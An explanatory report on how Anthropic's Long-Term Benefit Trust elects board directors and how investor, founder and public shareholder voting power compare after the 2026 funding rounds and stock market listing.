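# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the power of its investors since the $380 billion funding round

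## Anthropic, its investors and the February 2026 funding round

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company best known for Claude, a family of AI models that write text and software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 (Fortune, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei was previously OpenAI's vice president of research, and president Daniela Amodei was its vice president of safety and policy, according to Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies.

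Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The phrase comes from its founding document and also appears on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock market listing.

Pursuing that purpose at the front of the field is expensive, because training a leading model and running it for customers both require data centres full of specialised chips, which Anthropic commits to pay for years ahead. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in the company's October filing. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the computing commitments in the same filing at roughly $800 billion, presumably counting more than leases. That is about twelve years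 of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when, by his figures, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion.

Yet by October 2026 Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors, and Mowshowitz reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. So the capital serves less to cover running losses than to back Anthropic's large commitments to pay for chips. Some suppliers have even become lenders. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent.

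### Shares, votes, boards and charters

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually gives its holder a claim on money (a slice of any dividend, or of the price if someone buys the whole company) and a vote at shareholders' meetings. The vote matters mainly because shareholders use it to elect the board, the directors who appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Shareholders do not run the company themselves. An investor with a tenth of the votes cannot order the company to delay a product, but can vote for directors who might.

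The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, creates the company under state law and fixes its purpose, its classes of shares and the votes that go with each class. A charter can separate a share's votes from its claim on the company's value, and Anthropic's now does so to an unusual degree. Some of its shares have a full claim on that value and almost no votes, while others have great voting power and no claim.

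Investors in a private company usually buy preferred stock, which gives them rights that ordinary shares lack. The financial terms of Anthropic's preferred stock, as Forge's *Anthropic stock* sets them out, are standard ones:

- A liquidation preference of one times the purchase price. If someone buys the company or it winds up, the investor can take back what it paid before holders of common stock receive anything.
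- Conversion at one to one. The investor can instead swap each preferred share for a common share and take the same slice as everyone else. It must choose, because the shares are "non-participating": it cannot collect its money back and a slice of the remainder too.
- A 6% dividend that does not accumulate. If the board declares no dividend in a given year, the company owes nothing for that year later on.

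A hypothetical sale illustrates the first two terms. Most buyers in the February 2026 round paid $259.14 a share. If another company had bought Anthropic soon afterwards for $190 billion, half the round's valuation, a common share would have sold for about $130. The February investors would have used their preference to recover the full $259.14. The sale price would have been enough to repay all investors, since Anthropic had raised $57 billion in total by then, according to Fortune. Holders of common stock, typically founders and employees, would have borne the loss. In a sale at $1 trillion, the investors would have converted their shares to common stock and shared in the gain. These terms protect investors against a fall in price but give them no say over how Anthropic develops AI. They also ordinarily lapse when a company lists on the stock market, because its preferred stock then converts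 into common stock.

Two further pieces of Anthropic's structure are less common.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. It elects directors to a majority of the board's authorized seats through a single Class T share, which carries no economic rights.

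### The terms of Series G

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion Series G funding round at a valuation of $380 billion. Five months earlier, in the Series F round, investors including GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had valued the company at $183 billion. GIC and Coatue, an American investment firm that runs hedge funds, led the Series G round. D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX co-led it.

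Anthropic named 39 investors. It described most of those that did not lead the round as "significant", so there may also have been smaller ones it did not name. Four of the 39 invest state money: Singapore's GIC and Temasek, the Qatar Investment Authority, and MGX, a state-backed technology fund in Abu Dhabi. Others are hedge funds and trading firms, including D1, Appaloosa, Whale Rock and Jane Street. Most of the rest are venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Lightspeed, large asset managers such as BlackRock and Fidelity, and investment arms of banks. Microsoft and Nvidia are strategic partners, meaning they also do business with Anthropic.

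Some of the $30 billion raised in Series G had been pledged earlier. In November 2025 Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to CRN Asia's *Amazon-Backed Anthropic inks Microsoft, Nvidia deals*. As part of the same agreements, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure (Anthropic 2025). In February Anthropic said only that the round included "a portion" of the two pledges.

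The public statements do not show how large that portion was. On NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), two weeks after the round, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of a $10 billion investment in Anthropic without saying how much of it was part of Series G. Because the round included only a portion of the $15 billion, more than half of the round came from other investors.

What did the money buy? The $380 billion is a "post-money" valuation, which means it already includes the $30 billion, so the division is simple:

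$30 billion ÷ $380 billion ≈ 7.9%

An even split of the round among the 39 named investors would give each about 0.2% of the company. Anthropic did not publish the actual split, which was surely uneven, but even an investor that put in a third of the round would have received less than 3% of the company.

Counting shares gives a slightly different figure. At $259.14 a share, a $380 billion valuation implies about 1.47 billion shares, and Forge lists about 128 million, or 8.7%, under the Series G label. The difference comes from about 15 million shares issued at lower prices, most of them at $20.93. These probably came from older notes that converted into stock at a price fixed long before. Without them, the investors who paid the full February price hold about 7.7%. By any of these counts, the Series G investors could not have taken control of the board by outvoting everyone else, even if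 they had all acted together and all their shares had carried votes.

Some investors hold much more. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Amazon and Google were each projected to own a larger share of Anthropic after the listing than all investors together bought in Series G, though generally without votes.

### From Series G to the listing

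Series G was the largest round in Anthropic's history for about fifteen weeks.

- May 28, 2026: Anthropic raised $65 billion in Series H at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times February's.
- June 1: Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator.
- October 26: the company filed its draft prospectus publicly, with a new voting structure in it.
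- November 17: in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company proposed to offer 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each.
- November 18: Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, above that range, and raised the number of shares to 980 million.
- November 19: trading began on Nasdaq, the American stock exchange, under the symbol ANT.
- November 20: the sale closed. The banks running it had used their option to buy a further 147 million shares.

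The public offering brought in $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. At the same time, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of shares privately, at the same price of $83, to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). All seven make chips or memory, or rent out computing power.

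Members of the public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven companies, all strategic partners, bought Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, and gains a vote, when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

(The $83 price does not compare with February's $259.14 or with the $589.01 that most Series H investors paid. Multiplied by the roughly 1.64 billion shares that the May valuation implies, $83 would make the entire company worth about $136 billion, barely more than the listing itself raised. Anthropic must have divided its old shares into many new ones in between.)

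Anthropic's three sales of stock in 2026 raised about $213 billion before fees, of which Series G accounts for only a seventh. Dividing money raised by valuation, as above, gives 7.1% for Series F, 7.9% for Series G and 6.7% for Series H. After allowing for the way each new round dilutes earlier holdings, these three rounds together sold about a fifth of the company in under nine months. Any argument that investors are too scattered to matter has to hold for the whole series of sales and for the partners with much bigger stakes, as well as for the February round.

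### The question the round raised

Investors who bought in at a $380 billion valuation expect the company to grow enough to justify it. Anthropic's mission could at some point require it to forgo growth, for example by holding back a profitable model that it judges dangerous or turning down a large customer. Series G made it urgent to ask whether Anthropic's safeguards, above all the Trust and the company's status as a public benefit corporation, would constrain it when its mission conflicts with its investors' returns. People who have looked at the structure give three different answers.

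Anthropic's defenders think the safeguards work. Trustees who own no stock choose most of the board, and investors have no ordinary way to vote those directors out because their holdings are small or carry no votes. On this view, how much money Anthropic raises matters little, because investing does not give investors control of the board majority.

Sceptics think the safeguards are too weak. The Trust's power to elect directors protects little if others can easily bypass it, and Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz also doubts that the Trust is suited to the job, calling it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Investors can also exert pressure without votes, because a company facing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills has reason to keep its financiers content.

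The third answer comes from the investors' side and makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the structure shields Anthropic's managers from the people who own the company. In June 2026, before the voting terms were public, the investment site Augment observed in *Anthropic's S-1* that most technology companies ask buyers of newly listed stock to accept founders with extra votes. Anthropic, it wrote, would ask them to accept "oversight by a trust whose mandate is explicitly not shareholder return". The draft prospectus, which came out in October, showed that buyers would have to accept both. In addition to the Trust's share, a company owned by the co-founders would hold a Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

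The sceptics and the investors' advocates may both be right. If the founders hold enough votes to outvote public shareholders, they and the employees could also hold much of the vote needed to overrule the Trust.

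## How the Trust elects the board

The Trust's power over Anthropic consists almost entirely of the right to choose directors. Anthropic stated on the cover of its October 2026 draft prospectus that the Class T share carries no vote on matters put to shareholders generally, so the trustees have to act through the people they put on the board. Their strength depends on both how many seats they may fill and how many they have filled. For most of the Trust's life, they have filled fewer seats than they were entitled to.

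### From a committee to a class of stock

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it wrote that the investment documents for its 2021 Series A funding round had included an earlier version, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time in between to look for suitable members and have lawyers search the design for weaknesses.

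Anthropic's reasoning started from the fact that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The company's status as a public benefit corporation lets its board weigh the public interest, but the public cannot make the board do so. People who might suffer from a dangerous AI model without ever having dealt with Anthropic lack even the power of customers and suppliers to bargain over prices and terms. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", which would choose directors with those people in mind.

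Anthropic intended the Trust for extreme events and did not expect it to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions. One example it gave was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

Anthropic created Class T stock by amending its charter when its Series C round closed in May 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design the Trust's legal form as Anthropic's outside lawyers and described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a "purpose trust", which holds property to serve a stated aim, whereas most trusts hold property for the benefit of particular people. The Trust's aim mirrors the one in Anthropic's charter. The Trust holds the Class T stock, which gives it the power to elect directors. That stock still had a very small financial claim on the company in 2023 but now has none.

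In the same round, Anthropic also created a board seat for a director whom Series C and later investors would elect, so that investors would keep a direct voice on the board. Series G investors whose preferred stock carried votes presumably gained a say in that election in February 2026.

### The milestones

The Trust was to elect one of the board's five members at first, then two, and then three. Each increase would come after a certain time or once Anthropic had raised a certain amount of money. Anthropic said it was going slowly because it wanted a chance to correct an experimental design, and because it thought a young company often works best with few parties involved in governing it.

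For the last step, to three seats, the charter set the earlier of two dates:

- May 24, 2027, four years after Series C; or
- eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total.

The funding condition was met first, by a wide margin. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a June 2024 reading of the charter, put the Trust's right to a second seat in July 2024 and its right to a third in November 2024. The right to the third seat begins eight months after the board determines that the company has raised $6 billion, so the board must have made that determination in about March 2024.

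The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board two and a half years before the final deadline because investors had put in money so quickly. Under the 2023 terms, raising money brought the Trust's power forward, so it is a little too simple to see the Trust and the investors as rivals. But the $6 billion step was the last in the schedule, so Series G triggered no further change under it.

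The board expanded in February 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, dates the Trust's right to elect four of seven directors to that month, citing Anthropic's charter as a private company. The appointments fit this date. In 2025 the board had five members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi (the investors' director), the software executive Jay Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, became the sixth director in February 2026, so the board must have had more than five seats by then.

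The February date is therefore very probably right for "four of seven". The right to a majority was already fifteen months old by then.

When the board grew from five seats to seven, the Trust's share of the seats fell from 60% to 57%, and its majority stayed at one seat. One new seat went to the Trust and the other to the holders of common stock, who had elected one director under the 2024 charter and now elected two. Investors in preferred stock still elected one director, so their share of the board fell from a fifth to a seventh in the same month that they invested $30 billion.

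The change also resolved a mismatch between the charter and the board. The 2024 charter let common stockholders elect one director, preferred stockholders one and, from November of that year, the Trust three. But in 2025 the five board members were both Amodeis, Razavi and only two directors whom the Trust had elected. Unless Anthropic had already changed the split, one of the Amodeis held a seat that the Trust had the right to fill.

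### Seats on paper and directors in office

The table sets the seats that the Trust had the right to fill beside the directors it had actually elected.

| Date | Event | Seats the Trust may fill | Trust-elected directors in office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Planned date of the Trust's first election | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | Anthropic announces the election of Kreps | 1 of 5 | 1 |
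| July 2024 | Right to a second seat begins | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | Right to a third seat begins | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Board grows to seven seats; Liddell joins | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| April 14, 2026 | Anthropic announces the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
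| October 7, 2026 | Kreps's seat is still empty | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |

Liddell's place in the last column is an inference, because Anthropic did not say when it announced his appointment that the Trust had chosen him. loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, inferred it by elimination in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Anthropic's next announcement supports the inference. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic wrote that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board", which means at least four of the seven directors. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan make three, and only Liddell could be the fourth, since the others were the two Amodeis and the investors' director.

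The word "now" in that sentence implies that Trust-elected directors had not been a majority before. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the announcement to April 14, 2026, about seventeen months after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority. When Anthropic announced Series G in February, the Trust had elected at most half of the directors in office.

The majority then lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May (loops presumes a conflict of interest), and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. Anthropic usually describes the Class T directors as a majority of the *authorized* members of the board, which remains true however many of their seats are empty.

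Nothing in the known terms stopped the trustees from filling their seats sooner, and a careful search for a director can easily take months, so the gaps don't prove that investors or founders obstructed the Trust. AI Lab Watch asked why the first election came about eight months after its planned date and found no answer in the charter. The Trust also appears to be a party to a "Voting Agreement" that Anthropic had not published by early October, and loops warned that it could require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways.

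An empty seat mattered because the chief executive could break ties under the charter in force just before the listing, provided that he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. With six directors in office, the three whom the Trust had elected could vote together against a proposal and still lose if Dario Amodei and the other two supported it. If the three had moved to dismiss Amodei, he would presumably have had a conflict and lost his extra vote, but the motion would still have failed if the board had split evenly.

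Under earlier versions of the charter, the directors elected by the Trust could not always have approved a decision on their own, even if the Trust had filled all its seats. Certain matters, listed in a private agreement between Anthropic and its investors, could require the approval of either the director elected by the investors or 61% of all directors. Three directors out of five are 60%, and four out of seven are 57%, so the Trust's directors would have needed one more vote or the consent of the investors' director. The charter that loops read in October 2026 no longer contained this rule, though loops thought the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

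### The five classes of shares

The Trust kept its four board seats after the listing, but the listing changed who elects the other three. Since then, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, at one vote a share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
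| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Full |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors | None |

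"General matters" include the election of every director outside the Trust's four seats. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two of those three directors and holders of preferred stock elected one. Now a single general vote fills all three seats, and the founders' share alone carries a majority of that vote. Outside investors have therefore lost the one seat they used to fill. Razavi may well stay on the board, but in an election she, like any other candidate for her seat, would need the founders' support.

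The founders' combined vote exceeds 50.1% because they also own Class A shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.7 billion for the seven. It also reports that Anthropic placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in its own Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company and at least that proportion of the Class A shares. This adds about five percentage points to their vote, bringing it to 55% or more if they all vote the same way.

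Anthropic warned buyers in the October filing that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

The exception is when no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, three founders might want one candidate for the board, three want another, and the seventh abstain. If 70% of the Class A votes went to the first candidate, 70% of the Class F votes would too, so the Class A holders would in effect decide the election.

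Amazon and Google, the largest outside owners, have no say in who sits on Anthropic's board, at least through their shares, because those shares are Class N. Together they own more than a quarter of the company, according to the final prospectus's figures as reported by Zinner.

Employees' Class E shares do not count in the election of directors either, though on Mowshowitz's reading they would count towards overruling the Trust.

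On September 17, 2026, Anthropic merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. This did not change the Trust's powers, which are attached to the class and did not depend on the number of shares.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that if the Class F share ever ceases to exist, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer of their shares could replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. It would slow Anthropic's public shareholders even more. They would then control the general vote, but that vote fills only three seats, so if Anthropic spread those seats evenly over the three groups, shareholders could change one director a year.

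### The seat that needs consent

Anthropic wrote on the cover of its draft prospectus that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors". Zinner, working from the final prospectus, notes an exception for one of the four seats. The trustees can appoint or remove the director in that seat only with the approval of the board's Nominating and Governance Committee.

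Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which can limit the Trust's control of the board. She is a founder of Anthropic, its president, the chair of its board and one of the owners of Founder LLC. Nasdaq's rules would ordinarily keep her off the committee, because they require independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company". According to KSL, Anthropic has that status because of the Trust's power over the board, and it has used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee.

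To see how the consent requirement works, suppose that all seven seats are full and the board is about to approve releasing a model that the trustees judge too dangerous. The trustees decide to replace a majority of the directors.

1. They can remove three of the Class T directors and elect new ones without asking anyone.
2. They can replace the fourth Class T director only if the committee consents.
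3. They cannot touch the other three directors, whom the general vote elects and whom the founders can therefore choose.

The trustees can change three of the seven board seats on their own, one short of a majority. If they fell out with the founders, they would need the committee's agreement to replace most of the board. The usual description of the Trust as electing most of the board is accurate but leaves out this limit.

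This does not necessarily make the fourth Class T director an ally of the founders. The trustees and the committee must both accept a candidate for that seat, and its holder can lose it only if both agree, so that director can risk displeasing either side. If the three new directors opposed the model's release and the three from the general vote supported it, the fourth Class T director would decide.

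The trustees would be worse off if the seat were empty. If its holder resigned and the committee rejected every candidate the trustees proposed, the board would have six members. If the listed company has kept the old rule on ties, the chief executive would decide a three-to-three vote, and the founders' side would win without persuading any other director.

The trustees might be able to get around the committee by changing its members, but they would still need the vote of the fourth Class T director. Boards ordinarily appoint their own committees by majority vote. If Anthropic's board does so, the three new directors and the fourth could together install a friendlier committee, which could then consent to any further change the trustees wanted.

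The example concerns only an open conflict, when the trustees would want to act quickly and against the founders' wishes. At other times, the Trust's directors have real standing on the board. In October 2026, Narasimhan and Liddell were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings was the board's lead independent director.

### Advance notice

Trustees who want to change the board before it makes a decision need to know that the decision is coming. The charter therefore obliges Anthropic to tell the Trust in advance about certain actions. The company described them in 2023 as actions that "could significantly alter the corporation or its business", and Morley and colleagues as key actions by the board that may materially affect its business or organisation. Readers of the charters from before the listing have picked out two in particular:

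- **The transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model.** This example comes from loops, who read the charter as Anthropic had amended it in September 2026.
- **The sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the total voting power.** Here the Trust must have five calendar days to intervene, under a rule that AI Lab Watch found in the 2024 charter and that took effect in July of that year. According to loops, a similar provision was still there in the autumn of 2026.

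Both are examples from a longer list. Notice does not give the trustees a veto over any of them. The trustees can use the time to talk to the directors they have elected or to replace some of them, but stopping the transaction is then up to the board. Five calendar days, which may include a weekend, is not long to replace directors. The trustees would have to meet, agree that the danger justified removing directors, find successors willing to serve at once and, if the founders opposed them, win over the director in the fourth seat. The process would go much faster if the existing Class T directors already shared the trustees' concern, and the notice period probably makes most sense on that assumption.

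The trustees can also request information without waiting for a formal notice. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. This right could matter more than the list of notices because it covers decisions that involve no transfer, such as the release of a new model, but it helps only if the trustees know what to ask about.

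The threshold for stock sales is high, at 50% of the voting power. AI Lab Watch would have preferred 2%, though it admitted that it did not know how much trouble the lower figure would cause. A 2% threshold would probably have covered Series F, G and H, provided that most of the shares carried votes, but none of the three came near 50%. Because the threshold counts votes, Anthropic could sell any number of non-voting Class N shares to its strategic partners without reaching it.

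The founders' Class F share, however, exceeds the threshold by itself, so if issuing a new share counts as a transfer, Anthropic would have had to give the trustees at least five days' notice before issuing it to Founder LLC.

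## The case that the safeguards bind the company

The Trust's designers meant it to work only through its choice of directors. The argument that it can still bind a company worth more than a trillion dollars starts with why directors behave as they do.

### From permission to incentive

Only shareholders can use votes and lawsuits against directors. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it also pointed out that companies often pay directors in stock. Votes, lawsuits and stock pay all push directors to put shareholders' returns first.

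Anthropic thought the ordinary arrangement serves the public worse when a company has larger "externalities", the economist's term for costs or benefits that a transaction brings to people who never agreed to it. Pollution from a factory is the usual example, and Anthropic also cited the danger that banks can pose to the whole financial system. It thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before, from economic disruption to threats to humanity as a whole. Laws and social norms restrain most industries that do this kind of damage, but they had not caught up with AI, so the company set out to build some restraint into its own structure.

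Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh harm to the public as well as the interests of shareholders. This would matter if the company finished a model that would earn billions of dollars, but its own tests suggested the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Directors of a conventional company who shelved that model would have to defend the decision as good for shareholders in the long run. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the law *permits* its directors to balance these interests, and in its November 2026 prospectus that the law *requires* them to.

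Even so, directors who may consider the public have little reason to do so if only investors can vote them out.

The Trust is meant to give directors a reason to hold back an unsafe model even when doing so loses revenue. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits, so they would lose no money if the company shelved the model. If they elect a director and can remove that director, the director answers to people who would not mind the lost revenue and may well object to a reckless release.

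The Trust takes over only one of the three levers, the power to elect and remove directors, and only for its own seats. Shareholders can still sue, though public benefit status gives directors a better defence, and the argument doesn't involve any change to how the company pays its directors. Anthropic itself claimed only that a majority of the board would be accountable to the Trust "as well as to stockholders".

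If control of Anthropic lies in its board seats, and the Trust elects most of them, the company can raise a great deal of money by selling stock without giving up control. Amazon and Google are the clearest examples, since together they own more than a quarter of the company but elect no directors.

The public's Class A shares do vote, but issuing more of them does not enlarge their combined part of the general vote. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares tomorrow, each existing holder's votes would count for half as much as before, while the Class F share and the Trust's four seats would keep their full power. By this reasoning it hardly matters whether a funding round brings in $30 billion or $300 billion. (In February 2026 the Class F share did not yet exist, so for Series G the argument has to rest on the Trust and on how small each investor's holding was.)

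### Why board seats and not a veto

Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues discussed in 2023 whether the trustees should have a veto over the company's decisions, but the reasons they gave for the Trust's design are also reasons against a veto.

The founders believed that safety and commercial success mostly go together. Anthropic's safety research depends on having the most advanced models to study, and revenue helps pay for those models. Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices, and rivals have little reason to copy a company that cannot compete. If that is right, the mission and the shareholders' interests usually favor the same decisions. Trustees who had to approve every launch and contract would then slow the company down and seldom prevent harm.

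Anthropic also expected the board to keep making the important decisions, and the Trust to work through the board's incentives. A director who might have to explain a vote to the trustees has reason to ask about a model's dangers long before anyone proposes removing a director. The power to dismiss can therefore influence directors even if the trustees never use it. This is a strength of the design, but it is hard to check from outside, because there would be no removals whether the directors always took care or the trustees never paid attention.

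Morley and colleagues describe a duty to make sure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with a commitment to the people its conduct affects. The designers did not set the trustees up to advocate for safety alone, and trustees who tried to stop the company from making money at all would have trouble reconciling that with the Trust's purpose.

### An experiment that others could correct

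Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". It said one of its hardest problems was that the structure had to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, even though nobody could expect to get something so new right the first time.

The trustees choose their own successors. If they could also block every change to their own powers, a badly designed Trust, or a well-designed one with poor trustees, might be impossible to fix. The designers therefore added what they called a failsafe, which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power, because Anthropic expected to learn from the early years and have less need to change the design later, when a mistake would also do more harm.

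Other terms keep the trustees answerable in smaller ways. They serve one-year terms, so their colleagues reconsider them each year. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. The company can enforce the Trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

Morley and colleagues see these terms as balancing the trustees' independence with accountability, and the failsafe as protecting the stockholders. That helps explain why investors accept the Trust, since few people would buy into a company whose board majority answered to a committee that nobody could remove. But the failsafe is still an override, so the supporters' case depends on it being hard to use.

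### Founder control as protection for the mission

The Class F share came three years after the Trust. According to KSL, Anthropic justified it in the October filing by calling the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The share affects more than the election of three directors, because the general vote also decides shareholder proposals and would ordinarily decide whether to accept a merger the board had approved.

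The argument is most persuasive when a company is being sold. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, drew a comparison with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, Gadinis suggested, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. "This is the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid," Gadinis said. The directors of a public benefit corporation can consider who the buyer is and what the buyer would do with the company.

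Gadinis's example is about what directors may refuse. The founders' votes matter if a buyer bypasses the directors and makes an offer directly to the shareholders. Suppose someone who wanted to abandon Anthropic's safety testing offered twice the market price, and every holder of Class A and Class N stock accepted, including the founders. The buyer would own all of the company's economic value and have 49.9% of the general vote. With the Class F share as well, the buyer could fill three of the seven board seats, but would still have to override the Trust to control the board.

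Anthropic also planned for the founders' departure. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, and the staggered board then replaces it as a defence against takeovers. KSL links these arrangements to Anthropic's long-standing worry that authoritarians could gain control of AI. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission held the Class T share, the directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

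Founder control also protects managers from impatient shareholders. Investors who dislike a costly delay can propose their own candidates for the board, but they cannot win a vote that the founders oppose. Supporters can add that founder control need not hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control *causes* good returns, since the founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand extra votes.

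Gadinis thinks the listing may help as much as the rest of the structure, because a public company has to answer far more questions about what it is doing. But he told Ortutay that the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point.

### The Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledges

Anthropic's defenders can also point to the company's commitment of 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic made the commitment in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published eight days before the public filing. It said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers displaced by AI. At the $83 offer price, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion.

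Several conditions apply, which Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) collected by comparing the announcement with the October filing:

- **Approval.** Anthropic announced the 5% as "subject to stockholder approval". In the filing it reported that it had contributed the shares, and did not mention a vote.
- **Growth.** The board may add up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. The price must have closed above the new milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and its ten-day average must be above it too. The first three milestones are therefore $124.50, $186.75 and about $280, which could bring the fund to roughly 7%, 9% and 11%. The board does not have to add anything.
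- **Control.** The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Until the board approves a governance structure for it, the board itself decides what the fund gives away, and the fund may donate or sell its shares.
- **Politics.** Anthropic promised in the announcement that none of the fund's equity would go to lobbying or political giving, but did not repeat the promise in the filing.

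Anthropic contrasts the fund with the ever larger stock awards that technology companies often promise their executives. Without such awards, executives have one less personal reason to chase a higher share price. But the fund receives more shares only if the price rises, so the mission benefits from Anthropic's growth, and the fund creates no particular reason to forgo any of that growth.

The founders' pledges bear more directly on their motives. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity (80% of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported it in June). At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. A founder who does this gains much less from each further rise in the share price than one who keeps everything, though $4 billion is still a large personal stake in one company.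 In the announcement, Anthropic set no date for the donations.

The Class F share carries the founders' power over the general vote separately from their stock. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could therefore give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. Supporters see this as separating control from personal profit.

Anthropic says "roughly 20%" of its shares are intended for the public good, counting the fund, the founders' pledges, and a programme in which it matches stock that employees pledge. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so their pledges come to about 8%. The fund holds 5%, which leaves about 7% for the employees' pledges and the company's match.

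### What the case takes for granted

The supporters' argument holds together if its premises are true. Several of them are matters of fact:

- Directors can give up a large amount of revenue for the mission without a court stopping or punishing them.
- The trustees are independent of Anthropic's managers as well as its investors, learn of dangers in time, and would really remove a director.
- The directors they elect either share their concerns or care about keeping their seats. The threat of removal means little to a director who would happily leave.
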